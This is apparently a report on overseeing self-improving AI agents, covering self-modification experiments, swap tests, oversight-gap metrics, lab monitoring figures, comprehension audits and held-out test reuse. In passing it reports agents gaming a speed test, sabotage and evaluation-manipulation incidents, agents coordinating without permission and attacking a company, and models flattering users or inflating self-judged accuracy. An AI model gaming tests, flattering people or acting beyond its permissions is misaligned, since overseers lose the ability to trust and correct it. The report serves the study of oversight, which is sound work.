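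Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. If they are right, the coding score also measures how well the agent can improve itself, and overseers need no separate measure.

### When the best agent is not the best parent

Results from a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, cast doubt on this. Its developers found that an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants, according to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). The developers therefore choose which agent to modify next based on how well it and its descendants perform.

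Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and each of its three children solves 20 of 60. Agent B solves only 24, but each of its three children solves 33. On their own scores, A is the better agent. With the children included, A's family has solved 90 of 240 tasks (37.5%) and B's has solved 123 of 240 (51%), so B looks like the better parent.

Liu and colleagues give the rule in detail. For each agent, the system adds up the successes n_s and failures n_f of the agent and all its descendants, and then draws a random number from the distribution

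Beta(κ(1 + n_s), κ(1 + n_f)).

In effect, this draws a plausible success rate for the family. The draw is usually high for families with good records. It is sometimes high for small families too, because their success rates are more uncertain, and this gives them a chance to grow. A larger κ makes the draws less random.

An overseer who watches only the top score would follow A and could miss that the rapid progress will come from B's line. The family record corrects this, but only after the children exist. It also doesn't separate the parent's skill at editing from other things the children inherit, such as code that happens to be easy to improve.

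### Agents that learn how to improve

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks where skill at the task is less closely tied to skill at self-editing. Getting better at writing poems, for instance, does not obviously make an agent better at editing its own code. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. Its task agent does the work, and its meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself.

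The hyperagents practised predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to walk. They also built tools that nobody had asked for, including a performance tracker and a memory file for conclusions and plans. The tracker recorded every generation's score and compared recent averages with older ones. In one entry in the memory file, a hyperagent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

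To find out whether such tools made them better improvers, the researchers moved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured

imp@50 = best agent's test score − starting agent's test score,

where the best agent is the one that does best on separate validation tasks among those produced in 50 rounds. The meta agent stays fixed during those rounds, so the result reflects how well it improves task agents and not whether it can improve itself further.

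| What they transferred | Median imp@50 over five runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The experienced hyperagents and the untrained one all started with a score of 0.0 on the new task, mathematics grading. An overseer who tested them at that point would have found no difference, even though only the experienced ones were about to improve greatly.

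The untrained agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required form, so part of the experienced meta agents' gain came from fixing the format. Their advantage shrank over time. When the meta agents could change as well and had 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and the untrained one reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the final score. Faster early progress still matters for oversight because it leaves people less time to notice what is happening.

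People can read the tracker and the memory file, so this kind of gain is easier to find than one stored in weights, but they might not consider it important. If the payment company's engineers saw that their agent had begun to log its own scores, they would probably approve the change as good record-keeping.

### Do better agents make better edits?

The public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine provide evidence against the idea that its agents became better at improving themselves. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He compares parents and children on the SWE-bench tasks they had both tried. Stronger parents did not produce larger gains, and the average gain from an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. A typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

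The edits also don't seem to have dealt with the failures that prompted them. Over 145 edits on the two benchmarks, the child solved the failed task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time, and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the editor change a range of lines without rewriting the whole file. (Feedback can direct an edit in other settings. In a controlled experiment with a small Qwen model, showing it a particular failure made it 20 percentage points more likely to repair that failure than showing it a similar one. But such repairs did not reliably raise the score on new questions.)

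Trying many changes and building on the ones that happened to help could account for the whole rise in score from 20% to 50%, even though the average edit did little. Rong He simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average, some helpful and some harmful, and applied the system's own rules for choosing parents. In the median simulation, the best agent scored 51%. With the original agent making every edit, the simulation gave 44%, compared with 39% in the real run. Without an archive, it gave 24%, compared with 23%. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows that this explanation is sufficient but does not rule out others.

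Agents that edited themselves did have one advantage in the logs. Their edits produced a working agent more often than the original agent's edits did, in 49% of attempts compared with 33% on SWE-bench, and 75% compared with 23% on Polyglot. Between the first and second halves of the SWE-bench runs, the self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% to 55%, while the original agent's fell from 42% to 23%.

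Some of this gap may come from the original agent's growing trouble with unfamiliar code. The gap still reflects a limited improver gain, because 100 attempts gave about 49 versions to choose from instead of 33. This gain can't continue for long, since no success rate can exceed 100%. The best agent's benchmark score doesn't count failed attempts, but a company could easily do so.

The finding about edit quality leaves open the possibility that a skilled editor working on a strong agent produces smaller gains than a clumsy editor working on a weak one. A strong agent has fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to break. The self-editing runs cannot separate the editor's skill from the strength of the agent being edited, because each agent edited only itself. The runs in which the original agent was the permanent editor cannot separate them either, because it edited a different line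 of agents.

### The swap test

Chen and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. A later improver is better at system s if

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier).

If each improver works only on its own system, a run contains no case of two improvers working on the same system, and more runs of the same kind will not produce one.

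Suppose the payment company records how many points its agent gains in a week of self-improvement. The agent gains 6 points a week in the first month and 3 in the sixth, so the company concludes that self-improvement is slowing down. The table adds two results the company never collected.

| | Month-1 agent | Month-6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Month-1 improver | +6 (recorded) | +1 |
| Month-6 improver | +10 | +3 (recorded) |

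Here the later improver is clearly better, and the gains shrank only because the agent had become harder to improve. If the missing results were +3 and +6 instead, the two improvers would be equally good, but the company's record would be the same.

A swap test fills in the missing results:

1. Save the earlier improver, the later improver and a starting system.
2. Give each improver an identical copy of the starting system and the same budget.
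3. Test the systems they produce on tasks that neither improver has learned from or used to choose its changes.
4. Repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the averages, since one run may be lucky.

The copies have to be identical in everything except the improver, because two systems with the same score may not be equally easy to improve. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that both score zero, where any improver could add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. The budget also has to be set carefully, because 50 proposals from one improver may use far more computation than 50 from another.

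The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a permanent editor measures whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It is not a swap test, because the two runs soon produce different agents. The *Hyperagents* experiment is much closer to one. When only the meta agent changed, both improvers started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times.

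The result of a swap test holds only for the conditions tested. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier system, STOP, whose self-improved improver was better than the original with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or with Mixtral. A company that changes the underlying model would have to repeat the test. To show that improvement is speeding itself up, it would also need a series of swap tests in which the later improver's advantage keeps growing.

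Running the test even once on robots takes a lot of work. In their survey of self-improvement in physical AI, Luo and colleagues propose a version in which each improver first learns from how earlier faults were repaired and then faces new kinds of fault. The updated improver would then revise itself again, and they would compare the result with a revision it made using only its earlier knowledge. One repetition would need four robot learners and about 1,200 practice attempts, not counting the final evaluation or the time to reset the robots.

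### How often researchers run it

Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted to a public archive up to 17 October 2026. They found 90 studies that ran a self-improvement loop and described it in those terms. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver.

| Comparison in the 26 studies | Number |
|---|---|
| Same starting system, matched budget | 4 |
| Same starting system, budget not stated to match | 3 |
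| Changing improver against a fixed one over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 studies that made any comparison, but most of those comparisons did not test whether a later improver works better than an earlier one. Of the four that could test this, three favoured the later improver and one, STOP, had mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of the three, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original improver added 4.9. Some of the four may have tried each improver only once, since repeated runs were not required for inclusion.

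An independent human coder classified these comparisons and agreed with an earlier AI-assisted classification in 81% of cases. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, and it ended before the 3 November version of *Hyperagents*, which separates the two parts of the agent. Chen and colleagues had excluded the earlier transfer experiment because it moved both parts together.

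The census counts what researchers reported, so their readers can't tell whether the other 22 improvers were any better than before. Overseers inside a company can't tell either if the company keeps only the scores of successive versions.

### An inconclusive test: AIDE²

The question is hard to answer even when researchers set out to answer it, as the example of AIDE², the agent that found seven improvements in eight days, shows. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if the new version scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

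Over 99 rewrites, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. That hand-built agent also made the rewrites throughout the run. All seven improvements were to the inner agent, so the rising grade is not evidence that the improver got better.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent discovered in the first 50 steps and gave copies of it to two improvers, the discovered agent itself and the hand-built one. Each improver did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as improver and 0.782 with the hand-built one.

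The researchers call the result inconclusive. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps and the hand-built one after roughly 40. The discovered agent may be a faster improver, but with three runs each, the difference could also be chance. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run had reached, so the tasks may have left little room for improvement. If so, two improvers of different skill would finish at about the same grade, and it would be better to compare their speed.

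More runs would help, but the researchers say that a definitive comparison would be prohibitively expensive. If final grades typically vary by 0.01 from one run to the next, the researchers would need about 16 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between them. That is 32 runs in all, instead of the six they had.

The researchers found one change that the grade had missed. On a separate set of tasks, the agents wrote small programs for graphics chips and saw how fast each ran on its own. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see whether the speed-up survived. The starting agent exploited the narrow speed test in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent in 32%. The loop had never measured this behaviour or selected for it, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the change. The drop was welcome, but the grade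 would not have shown a rise either.

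## Whether people can keep up with the pace of change

AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of its research agent in about eight days, or roughly one every two hours. Its developers could study the results afterwards, but a company that relies on such changes has to understand them while more are arriving. The mathematical case for correction holds only if change is slow relative to correction. A company could fall behind without noticing, so it needs a way to measure whether its people are keeping up.

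### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe the problem in terms of supply and demand. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking an agent's work for errors. Oversight demand is how much of this the research needs, and oversight achieved is how much it gets. Then

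oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

Oversight capacity is people's ability to oversee the system, including their expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. It isn't in the formula because a company may not use all the capacity it has, whether to save money or through neglect.

Suppose the payment company's agent proposes 100 changes a week and each needs half an hour of careful review. Demand is 50 hours. The engineers have 60 hours available but spend only 35 on review, which leaves a gap of 15 hours that the company could close tomorrow. If the agent starts proposing 300 changes a week, demand rises to 150 hours, and using all 60 would still leave a gap of 90. (Hours are a crude unit. An engineer who cannot follow a change does not oversee it by looking at it for longer.)

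Automation could narrow the gap. Agents could take over routine coding and leave researchers more time for review. They produce detailed logs, often including their reasoning, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. A company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical with employees and unacceptable to most of them. AI could also speed up the development of better monitoring tools. Less oversight would be needed if AI systems came to make fewer mistakes than people do.

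Automation could also make it harder for people to keep up. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions than people do in the same time, and all of it may need checking. The agents' errors may be more frequent or harder to spot, and their results may depend on mathematics that no reviewer knows. If progress speeds up, each decision to build another model matters more. The company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to find faults.

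The volume of work adds to the demand for oversight whatever the company does, but some of the benefits depend on how the company uses its gains. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use the time they save to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

### What the proposed metrics would show, and when

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, five of which are most relevant to human correction. They warn that many of the 14 lag behind events but don't give a delay for each, so the timings below are inferred from how each metric works.

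| Metric | What it would show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which actions AI systems may take, and which need a person's approval | Before the system acts |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped a decision, and what oversight people exercised | When people make the decision |
| Researchers' time | How long people spend reviewing and debugging AI output | Within days or weeks |
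| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage or deceive | When someone detects the attempt, if anyone does |
| Retrospectives on defects | Faults in AI output, including those that reviewers missed | When the faults come to light, perhaps months later |

The earliest signals are the least informative about whether oversight works. When a company lets its agent start training runs without approval, the need for oversight increases before the agent starts a run, and a list of the agent's permissions would record the change. But the list only describes policy. Where the policy requires approval, an engineer can comply by approving every request without reading it.

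For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model, staff would answer a short survey on whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted more or less unchanged. Staff might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. Software would track how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens, but it could not tell careful reading from a glance.

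The incident count covers attempts to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or manipulate evaluations, whether or not they succeed. Like the intervention rate, it can rise because there are more faults or because people get better at noticing them. People outside the company may also be the first to detect an incident. In July 2026, a developer learned that its agents had been coordinating without permission only after another company disclosed that the agents had attacked it.

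Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap itself, because their purpose is to find faults that oversight let through. The company picks a random sample of AI-generated work and records who reviewed each piece, what defects emerged, how severe they were and when someone found them. The delay before defects are found can badly distort the result. Suppose the payment company merges 400 changes in January, of which 20 contain a defect that reviewers missed, and 800 in June, of which 60 do. If a quarter of such defects surface within a month and 90% within six months, then by the end of July the company knows of 18 from January and 15 from June. The recorded defect rate has fallen from 4.5% to 1.9%, although the true rate has risen from 5% to 7.5%.

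Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how long it took to find each defect, to allow a fairer comparison. Counting only the defects found in the first month gives the correct trend, with 1.3% for January and 1.9% for June. Adjustments like this don't help with defects that nobody ever recognises.

The metrics could also miss a sudden acceleration. A company might automate almost all its research and still progress at a human pace because people have to choose the research direction. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics, but progress could become much faster.

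The metrics also don't come with a level at which a company should stop. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, regard this as the metrics' main weakness. Setting a limit is hard even for people who worry about the risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether regulators should set fixed limits. One objected that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the danger that prompted it. Almost all favoured transparency.

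### What the laboratories report

Outsiders still learn about automation inside the laboratories almost entirely from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information". The companies' own evidence can also be thin. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

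Anthropic's September 2026 figure, that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, comes from an index with six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, which counts as "leads", Claude does most of the task and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The share of work at AL4 was under 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

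Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Those models might misjudge how much a model contributed, or staff might have begun to record Claude's part more fully. These errors could hardly explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but they make the exact figure uncertain. The definition also doesn't specify how much the supervisor knows, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

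Anthropic also published figures on monitoring, which Raj summarises. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

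People also supervise their own agents, so they see much more than 50 transcripts a week. But one supervisor is unlikely to notice a pattern spread thinly across many people's agents. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch such patterns. Whether a person hears of such a pattern therefore depends largely on whether the automated systems detect it and how highly they rank it.

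At OpenAI, agents' total running time overtook human working time in June. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent six minutes checking each hour of that work would spend about two and a half hours a day on checking.

People still steer much of the work that agents do. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, which may include some of the hardest to oversee. The figure is good evidence that agents still need people for long tasks, but weaker evidence that people understand the results, because a researcher can tell an agent to try again after a failed test without reading any of its code.

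OpenAI also reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took on more of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. This frees people for other work, but it may remove one of the ways they learned how their systems fail.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint on development at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote a more cautious statement from Anthropic, that review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes. A bottleneck is partly good for oversight because changes are still waiting for people to review them, but the company might clear the queue by reviewing less carefully.

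### Signs of strain in open-source code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for declining attention in public code reviews across 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents appeared in the data, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

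A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can comment on before someone merges it into the program. The table covers merged pull requests and leaves out accounts that submit them in bulk. Its last two rows follow from Bodkin and colleagues' monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
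| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bodkin and colleagues emphasise that comments per line fell by more than half, which they take as a hint that reviewers are paying less attention. But comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the drop comes from pull requests getting longer. Reviewers may be reading long changes less closely. The extra lines may also need less comment, since the count includes software-generated files and files copied from elsewhere. The share of pull requests with a human review hardly changed where no AI was detected. The share was lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but that difference disappears when repositories with more contributors are given more weight.

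Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% in June 2026, so much of the decline comes from newer or less active repositories. Bodkin and colleagues picked these accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI.

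AI left detectable traces in 17% of all pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave no trace, so the pull requests labeled "no AI detected" certainly include some AI-written code. Companies may also review their private code quite differently. The data are consistent with volume straining human review, but they don't measure how well reviewers understood what they approved.

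*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested developers' understanding directly in an experiment that randomised whether they had AI help while learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not save them a significant amount of time on average. Because AI access was assigned at random, weaker programmers choosing to rely on it cannot explain the difference.

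Much of a reviewer's work is reading and debugging, so the result suggests that automation can reduce a company's capacity for oversight even if no one leaves. But the developers were learning something new, and an engineer who has known the payment system for ten years might lose little by delegating work on it, at least until the agent has rewritten most of it.

### How a comprehension audit works

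Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and stopping work that depends on it if they don't. The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. **Learning the organisation.** Auditors, preferably from outside the company, study its methods and systems for a few weeks. They then follow its code, experiments and planned releases.
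2. **Choosing a contribution.** They select a piece of work with one purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. It may include hundreds of agent runs. They choose some for their importance or because of warning signs, and others at random.
3. **Preparing in private.** They read the specifications, code and results without telling the people responsible.
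4. **Calling a meeting.** They give those people too little notice to learn the work from scratch. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold.
5. **Asking questions.** For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they built, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to find things but not to produce answers, and they have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished.
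6. **Grading.** For every important aspect, at least one contributor has to give an adequate answer. The standard is high for design, the behaviour of the code and the research process, and lower for findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and contributors can appeal it. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that someone understands the work. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The company must not penalize individuals for a failure, so that they have less reason to hide what they do not know.

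Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a team that has built software to train many versions of a model and pass the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the software, and people reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well. When asked what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it, but it actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

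In the other example, an engineer cannot explain an odd benchmark result and has reasoned poorly about whether it matters. He still passes the audit, which tests understanding rather than the quality of the research, because he knows what he did and admits what he does not know.

### Cost, sampling and gaming

Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Not counting the initial training, it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's staff's, or about 45 and seven hours per audit. Finding auditors may be harder, because they have to be experts in frontier AI and willing to fail a company that can refuse them access. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators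 access comparable to its employees'. The plan would help with access, but it does not include testing what staff understand.

With so few audits, even a random sample can miss failures. If one contribution in ten would fail and auditors recognise every failure, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If auditors recognise only half of the failures, the chance falls to 68%. Even with perfect auditors, 22 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

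These sample sizes work well for detecting a general loss of understanding, which is the audits' main purpose, but much less well for finding one dangerous change. If a laboratory makes 500 contributions in a quarter and its staff do not understand one of them, 22 random audits have about a 4% chance of including it. Auditors would need warning signs to do better, and in the fictional example the only one among the review metrics was a drop in comments per line.

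Contributors could try to game the audit by cramming or by having an AI prepare their answers. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. The audit may also miss gaps in understanding if engineers learn about each change from a summary that the agent wrote. An engineer who has absorbed an accurate summary understands the change and should pass. If the summary leaves something out, she may confidently give the same incomplete account. The auditors would then have to find the omission in the code themselves, and they may be using AI to learn the code too.

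The prospect of an audit might still improve reviews that no auditor examines. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

Critics could also ask why people need to understand the work at all if AI reviewers become better at finding faults. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate, and that people should keep the job until someone makes a strong case that it is. In the meantime, an audit can slow the work down when people have lost track of it, which the metrics cannot do.

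### Understanding a change and foreseeing its effects

An engineer at the payment company might explain every line of the agent's new search tool, including how it explores folders and ranks files, and still not realise that it could map an unfamiliar system and find the passwords. The grading rules do cover security and ways the code can fail, so a good auditor might ask what the tool could reach outside the payment code. The company is more likely to discover the ability this way than from its rejection rate, but only if someone thinks to ask.

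Changes to a model's weights are harder to explain. Contributors have to explain which data they used, how they trained the model and what their tests found, but not what causes its behaviour. This exemption is reasonable because nobody could pass without it, but it covers the changes whose effects are hardest to foresee. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI's staff could presumably have explained why they had added a reward based on users' ratings. They might well have passed an audit and still released a model that flattered its users.

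## Tests kept out of the improvement loop

When people can't foresee what a change will do, they can test the changed system. The payment company might run each edited version of its coding agent on 500 past jobs and accept the edit only if the agent's score rises. But once the company uses the score to choose edits, it no longer fairly measures the resulting agent.

Suppose the agent proposes 20 edits that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

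1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The company would record an improvement, and a fresh set of jobs would show none.

Many self-improving systems use a looser rule and keep any version that beats the current best. Chen and colleagues, who carried out the census of self-improvement studies, calculate what happens under this rule if no change helps and luck affects each score independently. After 99 proposals, the number AIDE² tried, the system will have accepted 4.2 changes on average. AIDE² found seven improvements, so the count alone would be weak evidence that they worked. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the reported gain will average 2.5 points. Versions that face the same tasks share some of their luck, so a real system may accept fewer useless changes than the calculation predicts.

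*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a useless change gets accepted. The system may pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round, run so many rounds that one eventually passes by luck, or design new candidates using earlier results on the same test. The first two happen even with fresh tasks in every round, and statisticians have long corrected for them by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The usual corrections don't cover the third because they assume the candidates were designed without using results from the test. For example, an agent that learns it failed job 214 can write an edit that fixes only job 214.

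### Sealing the tasks

The simplest remedy is a held-out test. The payment company could set aside 200 jobs and let nobody see the results until it has made every choice, including easily overlooked ones such as how long to train or which of the week's versions to release. Chen and colleagues found that 90% of the 90 studies in their main group reported some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in any choice. In a random sample that a person coded independently, 45% used such tasks.

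A sealed test also becomes less reliable with use. If the company opens it, dislikes the score and goes back to another version, it has used the test to choose between versions. Testing each weekly version on a new set of 200 jobs would require 10,400 jobs a year, all with known good answers.

### Reusing a test safely

Sun and colleagues offer a way to use one set of tasks many times. Their framework, REUSE, works like this:

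1. Before the process starts, the developers draw a fixed set of evaluation tasks and keep it from the agent.
2. In each round, the agent proposes up to K candidates. It may use separate development data and the decisions from earlier rounds.
3. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the evaluation tasks. It counts the tasks that only the candidate solves and those that only the current system solves.
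4. It calculates how often a fair coin would give the candidate at least that many wins. A candidate passes if this probability is below a limit, and if several pass, the one with the largest gain replaces the current system.
5. The agent learns which candidate won, if any, and nothing else.

The last step is what makes reuse possible. With eight candidates, there are only nine possible announcements, so each round reveals about three bits of information about the test. A list of results on 2,000 tasks could reveal up to 2,000 bits. Because the agent learns so little, REUSE can count every sequence of decisions that the agent might have seen and allow for all of them. In round t, after p acceptances, the limit for each candidate is

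δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place the p acceptances among the earlier rounds. These limits add up to no more than α over all possible histories. So, with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement on the kind of task the test represents. REUSE spends part of each δ on estimating the least that an accepted change could have helped, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total gain.

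The drawback is that later changes need much stronger evidence. With α at 5% and eight candidates, the limit in the first round is 0.0016. If a candidate wins 15 tasks and loses 5, the probability of at least 15 wins in 20 coin tosses is 0.021, which would pass an ordinary 5% test but not this one. By round 100, after three acceptances, the limit is about 4 in 10¹⁶. If the test has 2,000 tasks and the candidate and the current system get different results on a tenth of them, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect grows from about 2.7 points in the first round to about 6.0 in the hundredth. With 10,000 tasks, it grows from 1.2 to 2.7.

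Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on one problem, predicting the type of forest cover from survey data. A small Qwen model proposed changes to the prediction program for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. The researchers checked whether each accepted change had really helped by using a separate set of 50,000 examples that no method used. The table covers five of the eight methods, with 30 runs at each test size. The first three columns of figures are for a test of 2,000 examples.

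| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain (points) | True gain with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| 5% test on each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Error limit split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

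The 89 false acceptances were 20.7% of all the changes that the population search accepted, the highest share of any method. REUSE had none, but splitting the error limit evenly also removed them all, and a plain 5% test removed most of them, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE had to count histories to reach zero. Unlike the even split, REUSE kept improving on the small test, probably because its first-round limit is 50 times as large, which lets through large early gains.

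The false acceptances also did little visible harm. The simplest rule finished with almost the same true gain as REUSE, and the reused test overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research has often found less damage from reusing benchmarks than theory allows. But the false acceptances matter more for oversight than for these averages, because each one is a change recorded as progress that did nothing for the task and may have other effects.

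The guarantee also no longer holds if the payment company's engineers look at the scores and tell the agent that it does badly on refunds, because the count of possible histories is then wrong. The guarantee covers future work only if that work resembles the jobs in the test.

### A grader with different errors

Sealing the tasks does not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that chose the changes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts. The model answered each school mathematics problem four times, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. A hidden check, which played no part in training, compared its final answers with the correct ones.

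After training, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct according to the hidden check, the same as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between acceptance and correctness did not grow, so the choice of reward seems to have caused the growth.

Judges built on other models also accepted more of the wrong answers after training:

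| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| A Llama model | 48% | 57% |
| A Gemma model | 76% | 92% |
| A larger Qwen model | 57% | 77% |
| First three, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Training against the three-judge panel made things worse. The panel then accepted 73% of wrong answers, compared with 41% before.

Chen and colleagues cite this study as an example of a more general problem. Let b be the selecting judge's bias towards a system's output, and let λ measure how strongly the final grader shares that bias. If the grader's other errors average out, then

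reported gain − true gain = λ × (increase in b).

Reusing the same judge gives λ = 1, and a grader with unrelated errors gives λ = 0. In Zhou's figures, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 points for the model's own judge, 9 for Llama, 15 for Gemma and 20 for the larger Qwen, so λ is roughly 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8 for the last three. Choosing a grader from another company reduced the shared error here but didn't come close to removing it.

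The judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was grading, even though it could see the given answer throughout. Just telling it to recalculate and to reject when unsure had left the figure at 72%. When Zhou trained the model with rewards from a judge that solved the problems without seeing the answers, the false acceptances never appeared. But the model did not become more accurate, so the better judge kept the measurement reliable without adding any ability.

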